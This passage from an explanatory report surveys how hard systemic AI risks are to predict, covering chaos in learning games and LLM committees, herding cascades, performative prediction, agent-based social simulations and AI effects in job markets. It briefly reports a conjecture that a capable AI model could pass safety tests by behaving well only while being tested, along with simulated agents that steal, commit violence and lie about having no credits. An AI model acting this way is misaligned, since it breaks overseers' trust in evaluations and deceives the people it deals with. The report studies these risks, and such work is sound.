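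The same difficulty affects tests of individual models. A model scores lower on EuroSafeAI's index if it endorses limits on a human right. But every democracy limits some rights, for example through libel laws, so a lower score may sometimes reflect an ordinary political opinion. Yu and colleagues point out that demographic groups can disagree consistently about how harmful the same scenario is, and they want benchmark designers to treat this disagreement as information instead of averaging it away. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions.

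Easy tests also tend to displace informative ones. Anyone can download an exam with an answer key and use it to grade a new model, whereas Lee's pricing study needed many long simulations and still covered only one kind of market. Exam-style tests can also make a company appear to have made its model safer when it has only made it more capable. Prandi and colleagues cite research in which high scores on safety benchmarks often reflected a model's general ability.

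Developers may also prefer not to test for these risks. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a company can retrain a model that gives dangerous answers and avoid bad publicity. But if the company finds a danger that it cannot remove by changing the model, it has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. They recommend that outsiders with better incentives lead this kind of testing. The conflict of interest would be especially sharp for a company that supplied all ten banks, because an honest test might show that some of its customers should buy from a competitor.

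## Is society too chaotic to predict?

A better test would have limited use if nobody could predict how society responds to AI. People often call society too chaotic to predict, using "chaotic" for at least four different problems. Only the first, the exponential growth of tiny differences, is chaos in the mathematical sense. The other three are that early accidents may decide the outcome, people may react to the prediction, and the worst events may be too rare to appear in the records.

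### How small errors grow

In mathematics, a system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. One of the simplest examples takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. The rule involves no randomness, but a slight error in measuring the starting value soon makes predictions unreliable.

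| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

An error doubles on average with each step, though in a single step it can almost quadruple or almost vanish, depending on x. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so an error of one millionth grows to fill the whole range. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

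The average growth rate of small errors is called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. An initial error ε grows to roughly ε × e<sup>λt</sup> after t steps. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for about

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

steps. For the rule above, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. A negative λ means that errors shrink, so the starting point hardly matters in the long run.

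### Do learning players behave chaotically?

Chaos can arise when players learn from one another, even if each follows a fixed learning rule. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer reported this in 2002 for two players learning rock-paper-scissors. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer studied how common it is by simulating pairs of players with 50 possible moves each and randomly drawn payoffs. Each player kept a score for every move and was more likely to choose moves with higher scores. After each round, the player reduced the old scores by a fixed fraction and added what each move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves.

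Players who forgot quickly usually settled on stable strategies if one player's gain was the other's loss. Players with long memories and unrelated payoffs often never settled, and their strategies cycled or moved chaotically. A forecaster can sometimes predict simple chaos by looking for a similar moment in the past, but many of these games varied in so many ways that no realistic record would contain a close match. Payoffs also alternated between calm periods and bursts of large swings, much as share prices do.

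*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) found that the conditions for stable learning become narrower as the number of players grows. Real markets have far more structure than the random-payoff games in that study, so the result doesn't establish that chaos would be normal in a market with thousands of AI traders. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) showed that chaos is possible even with two players and two moves each, but left open whether it matters outside simulations. Failing to settle isn't proof of chaos. The GPT sellers in Lee's pricing experiment never settled, but they could have drifted simply because they followed one another.

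Committees of language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can rerun them exactly. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five AI agents discuss a choice between three policies for 20 rounds. With all randomness switched off, identical inputs produced identical discussions. The researchers then wrote each of 12 scenarios in 20 ways that differed only in phrasing or layout. Committees given different versions of the same scenario diverged in their preferences over the rounds and often reached different decisions.

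Shimao and colleagues also ran committees through commercial AI services, where even identical inputs led to different discussions. In one scenario, when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles, the distance between repeated runs grew at a rate λ of 0.022 per round, doubling about every 31 rounds. When the agents used different models, still without roles, the rate was 0.095 and the distance doubled about every 7 rounds. Mixing models can protect a group against shared errors, but it made this committee harder to predict. Giving the mixed committee roles lowered the rate to 0.052. In other tests, letting agents draw on fewer past arguments also slowed the divergence.

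These growth rates are modest, and Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) examined where discussions diverge. They slightly altered a model's internal calculations as it chose a token (a word or part of a word). The text changed within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of trials when the two best candidates were nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 trials when there was a clear favourite. They followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording stayed different in all of them, but the final decision changed in only three.

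*Chaos in reason* (2026) found a similar pattern within a single model's reasoning. The difference between two runs' internal states shrank while they produced the same words, then jumped once their words differed. Because words change in jumps, the paper could not estimate a reliable overall Lyapunov exponent. AI discussions can therefore be very sensitive to small changes at a few moments and quite insensitive the rest of the time.

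### Hits made by early accidents

Early accidents can make an outcome unpredictable even in a system that later settles down. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) ran the same market eight times from the same starting conditions.

Their experiment, known as Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads indicated how appealing each song was by itself. The experimenters assigned the others at random to eight separate "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants could also see how many times others in their world had already downloaded it.

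Salganik and colleagues ran this experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a random grid. The second time, people who saw download counts got a list with the most popular songs at the top. Both times, seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and harder to predict, and the ranked list strengthened both effects. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this uncertainty, because every world had the same songs and similar listeners.

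Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks each song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. Before anyone listens, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. But if 70 of the first 100 listeners pick one song, its final share has a 95% chance of falling between about 60% and 78%. The outcome becomes more predictable as choices accumulate, unlike that of a chaotic system, which stays hard to predict however long we watch it. If AI assistants or booking conventions spread this way, early data on who uses them would be especially useful.

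An early lead may not last, however. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a similar market with 12,207 participants and showed some of them a false ranking that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the most appealing songs eventually regained their popularity.

Groups of AI agents seem to recover less reliably than groups of people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models, whose agents read the lyrics of 48 new songs and recommended the ones they liked. In the original human data, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal during the second half of 15 of the 16 worlds. With AI agents and a ranked list, it moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change was close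 to zero. With this list, for every model, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did.

The comparison with people is rough because the songs and tasks differed, and each AI world contained copies of only one model. More capable models herded less. Models without a reasoning mode were more than twice as unpredictable as people, but three of the five reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people when the list was ranked. The problem may therefore shrink as companies switch to better models, at least for tasks as simple as recommending songs.

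### When people react to the forecast

Predictions can also fail because people respond to them, or to policies based on them. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976.

The Lucas critique is that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people's choices depend on the policy they expect. Suppose inflation is usually 2% and unemployment 5%. In years when inflation unexpectedly reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%, because firms mistake the higher prices for higher demand and hire more people. If a government then aims for 4% inflation every year, unemployment will be lower only until firms expect the inflation. After that, the country will have 4% inflation and 5% unemployment. The old data were accurate, but they came from a time when nobody was trying to exploit the pattern.

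Goodhart's law is a related warning that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Suppose a regulator notices that colluding pricing programs keep prices unusually steady, and starts to investigate markets with steady prices. Sellers can then let their prices vary around the same high average. Trivedi and colleagues explain that such a measure captures a consequence of the behaviour and not its cause, so it can change while the behaviour continues. They add that a capable AI model might defeat a safety test in the same way, by cooperating only while someone is testing it.

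*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models such reactions mathematically. A performative prediction changes the thing it predicts, because people act on it. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose that 4% of borrowers would default if the bank expected no defaults, and that each percentage point of predicted defaults adds half a point through higher interest:

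actual default rate = 4% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

If the bank predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, 6% do. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 6%, but 7% default. It retrains again and predicts 7%, but 7.5% default. The predictions approach 8%, where the predicted and actual rates match. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so retraining no longer changes it.

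If each predicted point added 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the predictions would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition under which repeated retraining is sure to converge to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The model's loss, a score for how wrong it is, must curve upwards by at least γ around its best settings, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change when the settings or the data change. If the bank measures loss by squared errors, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. Retraining is therefore guaranteed to work at 0.5 but not at 1.2.

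A stable prediction can still do harm. At the stable point, the bank correctly predicts that 8% of borrowers will default, but its predictions cause half of those defaults, which an auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would miss.

Some kind of stability is possible even when the data react strongly to a model. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo recently showed that suitable learning methods lead to a stable mixture of models, however the data react to each one. The user then picks a model from the mixture at random. But this theory generally assumes that the same model always causes the same reaction. It can cover borrowers who change their applications to suit the bank's model, but not borrowers who get better at this over time while the model stays the same.

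Skills can change too. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who train with AI and start reading scans the way it does, while the AI learns from their confirmations. The doctors and the AI would agree more often, and a hospital might take this as a sign of accuracy even as the doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

### Disasters missing from the record

The worst outcomes may be missing from the data because the record is short. If a type of crash has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years of records will contain none. After 20 quiet years, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance was below about 14%. After four quiet years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, the limit would be 53%.

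Rare events can also make averages misleading. Suppose that losses of at least $1 million happen once a year on average, losses of at least $10 million once a decade, and losses of at least $100 million once a century. If the pattern continues up to a maximum of $1 billion, the true average is about $6.9 million a year. But the largest loss in a typical 20-year record would be about $20 million, and the record's average would be only $3 million a year. Average height doesn't have this problem, because people's heights vary far less than these losses do.

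Extreme events can happen without an extreme cause. Galla and Farmer's chaotic games produced more very large swings than a bell curve would imply, without any outside shock, and the flash crash of 2010 grew out of ordinary trading rules. So the lack of an obvious threat is not strong evidence that a market is safe.

### What remains predictable

Individual lives are hard to predict even with excellent data. In the Fragile Families Challenge (2020), 160 research teams used detailed records of thousands of American families to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction when a child was 15. The best models were not very accurate, and did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The records may have left out important causes, so this result does not show that lives are chaotic. Researchers can also predict roughly how many families will face eviction without knowing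 which ones.

Weather and climate differ in a similar way. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but climate scientists can project how much the planet will warm for a given rise in greenhouse gases. Even the rule 4x(1 − x) has predictable averages. From almost any starting point, its values average 0.5 over a long run, and about 20% of them are below 0.1.

Those averages hold only while the rule stays the same. If the 4 becomes 3.2, the chaos disappears, and x soon alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. The new average is 0.66, and no one could have learned it from even a perfect record of the old values. Climate scientists can rely on the laws of physics staying the same as the planet warms, but AI may change how firms set prices, how voters get information and how officials make decisions.

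Forecasters do well on many questions about society, and AI has nearly caught up with the best of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from people with outstanding forecasting records. However, the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate.

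These results show that AI forecasts well compared with people, but both could still be bad at the same questions. *The knowability of the future* is better evidence about predictability. It examined about a million contracts from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities. Events with an implied probability of 30%, for example, happened about 30% of the time. This held across twelve domains and for forecasts made hours to years ahead. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* notes systematic biases in some highly consequential areas.

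A forecaster can be this accurate while knowing very little. If one bill in ten becomes law, a forecaster who gives every bill a 10% chance will be right on average without knowing which bills are more likely to pass. Prediction markets also need questions with a deadline and a clear answer. They can forecast whether unemployment will exceed 5% in June, but not whether citizens have lost influence over the state, because that question has no deadline or clear answer.

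AI forecasts could change the outcomes they predict if many people rely on them. Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, making the three together equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. If many depositors asked such models whether a sound bank was safe, a shared but mistaken forecast that it would fail could start a run and cause the failure.

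The prospects for predicting systemic risks therefore depend on the question. The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Question | Prospects | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer will an office's queue be next month if submissions rise by 10%? | Good | Staff and applicants may adapt |
| How much would funds have to sell if share prices fell by 5%? | Good | Supervisors need data on the funds' debts |
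| How often will two banks' models make the same mistake? | Fair | The banks may change models |
| What share of income will workers receive? | Fair for next year, poor for 2040 | New technology and new laws |
| Which AI assistant will most voters use? | Poor at first, better later | Early accidents |
| When will the next market crash happen? | Poor | Small triggers, and traders who act on the forecast |
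| How would a democracy work if few people had jobs? | Very poor | No precedent |

The questions we have a good chance of answering are about fragility, meaning how badly a system would cope with a given shock. An engineer can work out how much weight would break a bridge without knowing when an overloaded lorry will cross it. Similarly, the more a fund has borrowed, the more it has to sell after prices fall, whatever caused the fall.

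Chaos may be a smaller obstacle to such predictions than reaction and novelty. Nobody has shown that markets or democracies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, and forecasters can deal with chaos by running a model many times from slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Weather services already do this, and researchers could do the same with simulated societies. But the resulting probabilities will be wrong if people change their behaviour in ways the model leaves out.

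Trivedi and colleagues argue that nobody can observe in advance how a new AI system will work at large scale among people who know about it and adapt to it. There are also far too many possible combinations of people, institutions and programs to model in full. These points argue strongly against detailed forecasts, but less strongly against general ones. Trivedi and colleagues themselves call these adaptations "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". For example, it was easy to guess that restaurants would respond to the bots, even though it was hard to guess that some in Britain would go back to the telephone.

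Forecasts are also hard to judge afterwards because people react to them. Suppose a supervisor warns that ten banks rely on the same faulty lending model, and the banks replace it in time. The crisis never comes, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying what will happen if nobody reacts, much as climate scientists make separate projections for different levels of emissions.

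## Can simulated societies replace benchmarks?

Researchers can simulate the same election repeatedly, which is impossible with a real one. In an agent-based model, many individual decision-makers interact and researchers observe the overall outcome. This can show effects that a test of a single AI model misses, such as a price war or an overloaded public office. Showing that a real society would behave the same way is harder.

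### How a simulation runs

In older agent-based models, researchers wrote a rule for every agent by hand. In Thomas Schelling's model from the early 1970s, households move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and a city can become sharply segregated even if every household would accept a mixed street. In newer simulations, a language model makes each agent's decisions, so researchers can describe a person or company in ordinary English instead of reducing them to a formula.

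Suppose a researcher wants to know how AI-written letters would affect a council that plans to close a clinic. She writes a short role for each of 1,000 residents, such as a retired driver who visits the clinic every week. On each simulated day, a program prompts a language model separately for each resident, giving it that resident's role, memories and a list of possible actions, and the model chooses one action. A conventional program, called the environment, then works out the consequences. If residents send 300 letters and the staff can read 100 a day, the environment adds 200 to the backlog, whatever the residents expected. It then updates the residents' memories, and the next day begins.

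After 60 simulated days, the researcher measures an outcome for the whole group, such as how long urgent letters waited. Language models' outputs are partly random, so she repeats the simulation perhaps 30 times. She then gives the residents AI assistants, changes nothing else and runs it another 30 times. The difference between the average results of the two sets of runs is the assistants' effect in the simulated town.

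### A test that improves as AI improves

Leibo recommends agent-based modelling because the agents will improve as AI does, letting researchers simulate more of the world. A fixed exam, by contrast, becomes useless once every model can pass it. One of Leibo's examples is a fishery that can last indefinitely while everyone uses nets but collapses if people start fishing with dynamite. A simulation with capable agents might reveal that kind of equilibrium selection risk before anyone used the new technology. Leibo does not suggest simulating indiscriminately, and recommends the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources.

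This argument is strongest when the simulated agents represent AI systems. For example, a simulated market of shopping assistants can use the same models that companies sell. The argument is weaker when the agents represent people, because a more capable model is not necessarily more like a person. Most voters have not read every manifesto and sometimes get bored, so an agent with complete knowledge and constant attention would represent them poorly.

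Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to use such simulations to stress-test public institutions. They suggest asking how many AI-written comments a consultation can receive before officials can no longer tell what the public wants. They also suggest asking how much less varied opinions become when most people use the same model, and how much harder a false belief is to correct after an assistant has agreed with it for a long time. The answers to the last two questions depend heavily on how people think, so the simulated people must be realistic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that simulated agents inherit their models' biases, and say that researchers should calibrate the results against real data.

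### A market, a naming game and five small towns

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 assistants shopped on behalf of customers among 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as live music. The assistants searched for restaurants, messaged them, received offers and paid.

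An order that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the dishes' average price, and any other order was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $10 on average, an assistant that found them for $9 gained $11 for its customer. An assistant that paid $9 at a restaurant without the live music the customer required lost $9. The researchers added up these gains and losses and ran each experiment five times.

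When the assistants received the three best matches, the best models brought customers' total gain close to the maximum. With an ordinary keyword search, longer lists of results led to worse purchases. Increasing the list from 3 results to 100 cut the total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest gap they report was 4.5-fold. If real assistants behaved this way, restaurants would gain more from replying quickly than from cooking well. A benchmark that presented all the offers at once would miss this problem. But neither the assistants nor the restaurants could learn from experience, so the experiment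 does not show whether the bias would last. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less biased.

A group of agents can also develop a preference that its members don't have when tested alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game in random pairs. Each player picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the pair matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

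When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memories picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By an agent's third game, this had risen to 56.3%, because agents reacted differently to equivalent histories depending on which letter had come up. More games then ended in agreement on M, which made agents even more likely to choose it.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up from 2% to 67% of the group to overturn an established convention. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. Ashery and colleagues therefore advise extra care when using such agents to simulate human societies.

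*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) gave its agents much more freedom. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents in roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. Every agent had a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. Agents could die if they ran out of energy. They could also pass laws at the town hall with 70% of the vote. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the software allowed all three. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

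| Model | Agents alive at the end in its own town | Violations as a share of actions, own town | Violations as a share of actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Grok's violation rate there was less than a tenth of its rate in its own town, which suggests that an agent's conduct depends on the agents around it. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the norms of the surrounding agents, but Grok agents may have had fewer other Grok agents to fight with. There is much less evidence that badly behaved agents make well-behaved ones worse, because Claude's increase came from three violations in 8,168 actions. The figures also come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues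 report that across several runs of each town the overall pattern stayed the same, but the numbers varied.

The results also depend on what is measured and how. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed deception, including 18 cases in which agents falsely claimed to have no credits when asking for some. In the mixed town, an AI classifier flagged 28 possible deceptions, but the town's records confirmed only 12.

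### Elections, parliaments and economies

Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), in *PoliticalSim*, built one of the most complete recent simulations of democracy. It includes elections modelled on those in seven countries, a parliament that considers 100 invented bills, interest groups, and officials who negotiate budgets. Researchers can switch one mechanism off and leave the rest unchanged. For a legislator elected by a district, the simulation defines the value of a bill as

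0.7 × s × (effect on the district) + 0.3 × s × (party's position) − 0.5 × s²

Here s is the size of the bill, where 0 kills it and 1 leaves it unchanged. If a bill's effect on the district is −1 and the party's support counts as +1, every version of the bill has a negative value for this legislator, who does best to kill it. A legislator elected from a party list has no district, so the party's position gets full weight and the unchanged bill is worth 0.5.

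This allows researchers to compare electoral systems, but the weights are assumptions, as Onami and colleagues acknowledge. Swapping the 0.7 and 0.3 would make a version about half the size the best choice for the district's legislator. An apparent finding about parliaments could therefore come from the equation rather than the agents' reasoning.

Another problem with simulated elections is that the language model's training data may include the real result. Onami and colleagues replace the parties' names with neutral labels to prevent the model from reproducing it. However, they also tell the simulated voters how the previous election went and adjust the voters' party loyalties towards its results. The simulation could therefore rank the parties correctly even if the voters' decisions added no information.

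*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports simulated vote shares for the 2021 Czech election that were about as accurate as late opinion polls. But the models were released years after the vote. The paper measures the models' existing knowledge of the election, but it is hard to tell how much that knowledge influenced each simulated voter.

*FlockVote* (2025) avoids this problem by simulating the November 2024 US presidential election with a model from April 2024, which could not have been trained on the result. Using 1,000 agents in each of seven swing states, it predicted that Donald Trump would win six of them, and he won all seven. Swing states tend to move together, so picking one candidate by coin toss to win all seven would have had an even chance of doing better. The paper also came out a year after the vote, when the researchers knew the result. A forecast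 published before the election would have been stronger evidence.

Economics offers a better check against later data. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) combined standard economic equations with simulated households that learned from survey data instead of using a language model. Its forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were all within 0.8% of the real figures. But a large economy usually grows by only a few percent a year, so even a forecast of no change would normally come fairly close.

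The model was worse at predicting the sudden downturn of 2020. Once the researchers entered how much the pandemic had reduced working hours, it reproduced the fall in output and the later recovery. It was therefore better at simulating the consequences of a shock than at predicting the shock. Mi and colleagues also report that AI agents achieved 10% higher output under the pandemic shock when they used the simulation to choose tax policies. That output was measured in the same simulation, so it is weak evidence of what those policies would do in a real economy.

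### Looking right and being right

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 social simulations with language-model agents. In 15 of them, the only checks were subjective, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers asked a language model to judge this. Most relied on a single run.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that a simulation instead needs operational validity, meaning output accurate enough for its intended purpose. Suppose researchers simulate a social network to test a new way of ranking posts. The result depends on when users react to each other and how the ranking affects that, so it is not enough to show that people cannot distinguish the simulated posts from real ones. The review's search ended in March 2025, so it does not cover the more careful work since then. Some researchers make no claim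 to predict anything. *SimCity* (2025) reports that its simulated economy of households, firms, a government and a central bank matches well-known economic patterns, but warns that the simulation has not been calibrated to real data.

A simulation can also match a real pattern for the wrong reason. In Lee's pricing experiment, prices could stay high because sellers feared punishment or because they had all started high and stopped reacting. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes an older remedy, which is to require a simulation to match several patterns at once. A simulated market might have to reproduce the average price, the response to a price cut and the differences between shops, and few wrong explanations would reproduce all three.

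Trivial changes to the instructions can also alter the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They described the same personality in prose, as a list or as a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, but another model's by only 1 point. More runs would not solve the problem, because the format changed the average over 30 runs. Researchers also have to vary the wording and the model.

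Simulated people may also be too similar. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review which found that language-model agents tend towards an "average persona". This can reverse a simulation's result, as in this example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots. Suppose that one of 100 diners will hoard restaurant bookings whatever anyone else does, another will do it after seeing one person hoard, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first diner sets off the second, who sets off the third, until all 100 are hoarding. If the diners are replaced with 100 copies of the average diner, who hoards only after seeing about 50 others do it, nobody starts, and the booking system wrongly appears safe in the simulation.

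A simulation contains only the institutions that its designers include. Bansal and colleagues' market had no reviews or refunds, through which customers might punish a restaurant that answers quickly but cooks badly. Designers can add these, but only if they think of them. Akkil and colleagues let their agents invent new tools, but the agents in the five towns added only two, both minor.

### Mechanisms, rules and probabilities

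These weaknesses matter less when researchers only want to know whether something can happen. Ashery and colleagues needed only a few clear cases to show that agents with no detectable preference can form a group that has one. Their agents did not have to resemble people, because the finding is about AI. A developer could use such simulations to look for problems that its benchmarks miss, and still use benchmarks to compare models quickly and cheaply.

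Researchers can also use simulations to compare rules. For example, they could use Bansal and colleagues' simulated market to test a rule that assistants must wait for three offers before they buy. If the rule helped customers across several models, instruction wordings and market sizes, it would be worth trying in a real market, even though the simulation could not reliably predict the size of the benefit. Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should check a simulation more thoroughly if they want to base policy on it than if they only want ideas to investigate.

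Probabilities require the most evidence. If the council's office becomes overloaded in 30 of 100 simulated runs, 30% is a usable forecast for the town only if such percentages match how often real offices become overloaded. Researchers could check this for queues, because there are many offices and their backlogs are easy to measure, but they could not check it for a democracy in which few people have jobs.

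## What can be learned from AI already in use?

More than a billion people use AI, so researchers can study its real effects as well as simulated ones. These effects are hard to isolate because there is no comparable society without AI. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, but people who avoid AI are still affected by it. They read news that others wrote with it and compete for jobs with people who use it.

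### An advantage that disappears when everyone has it

Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 20 jobs, so each has a 20% chance. An AI tool that improves applications makes its users twice as likely as the other applicants to get a job.

| Applicants with the tool | Chance with the tool | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 18% |
| 50 | 27% | 13% |
| 90 | 21% | 11% |
| 100 | 20% | – |

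A researcher who gives the tool to 10, 50 or 90 random applicants will find each time that it doubles a user's chances. That helps an applicant decide whether to use it. But the tool creates no jobs, so once all 100 applicants have it, each has a 20% chance again. One applicant's use of the tool affects other applicants' results, which statisticians call interference. The results of applicants without the tool therefore no longer show what would have happened if it didn't exist.

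Experiments in real markets can also leave harm to other people unmeasured. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online job platform in 2021. Software corrected the spelling, grammar and style of the resumes of a random half. That half were 8% more likely to be hired than the rest, and employers were just as satisfied with their work. The researchers say they cannot tell how much of this gain came at other jobseekers' expense, though they expect the loss to others to be small.

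A later study found that an AI writing tool affected people who never used it. In April 2023, the platform Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote cover letters. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) estimate that access to the button raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, although that result is fragile. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, including for letters written without the button. Employers could not tell the two kinds of letter apart, so they relied more on work histories, which newcomers don't have. A worker who spent an hour on a letter therefore benefited less from it. A simple comparison of workers with and without access would miss this loss because it affected both groups.

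Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate a market where written applications give employers no information about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, but total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs. Their study also followed the market for only about five months after the button appeared.

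Researchers can measure interference by experimenting on whole markets. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) varied the share of young French jobseekers offered help across 235 local labour markets to check whether those without help did worse where more of their competitors had it. The help worked for those who got it, but partly at the expense of the others, and the programme had very little net benefit. A similar experiment with chatbots would be difficult because people in every town can already use them.

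Interference can also make an effect look too small. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, researchers showed people a message encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and its influence through friends led another 280,000 to vote. Counting only the people who saw it would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

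### What the Facebook experiments left open

After years of research, even the best experiments have not settled how social media affects democracy. Several took place around the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports one in which 23,377 users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. They saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures, including extremism and belief in false claims.

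Leaving the platforms had little effect on opinions either. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Those who left participated less in politics, mainly online, but the effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* likewise found no detectable effects when researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks.

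Other deactivation studies found different effects on polarisation. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people who left Facebook became less polarised, knew less about the news and felt better. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* repeated the test during the 2022 French election and combined the results with earlier ones. On average, leaving improved well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile.

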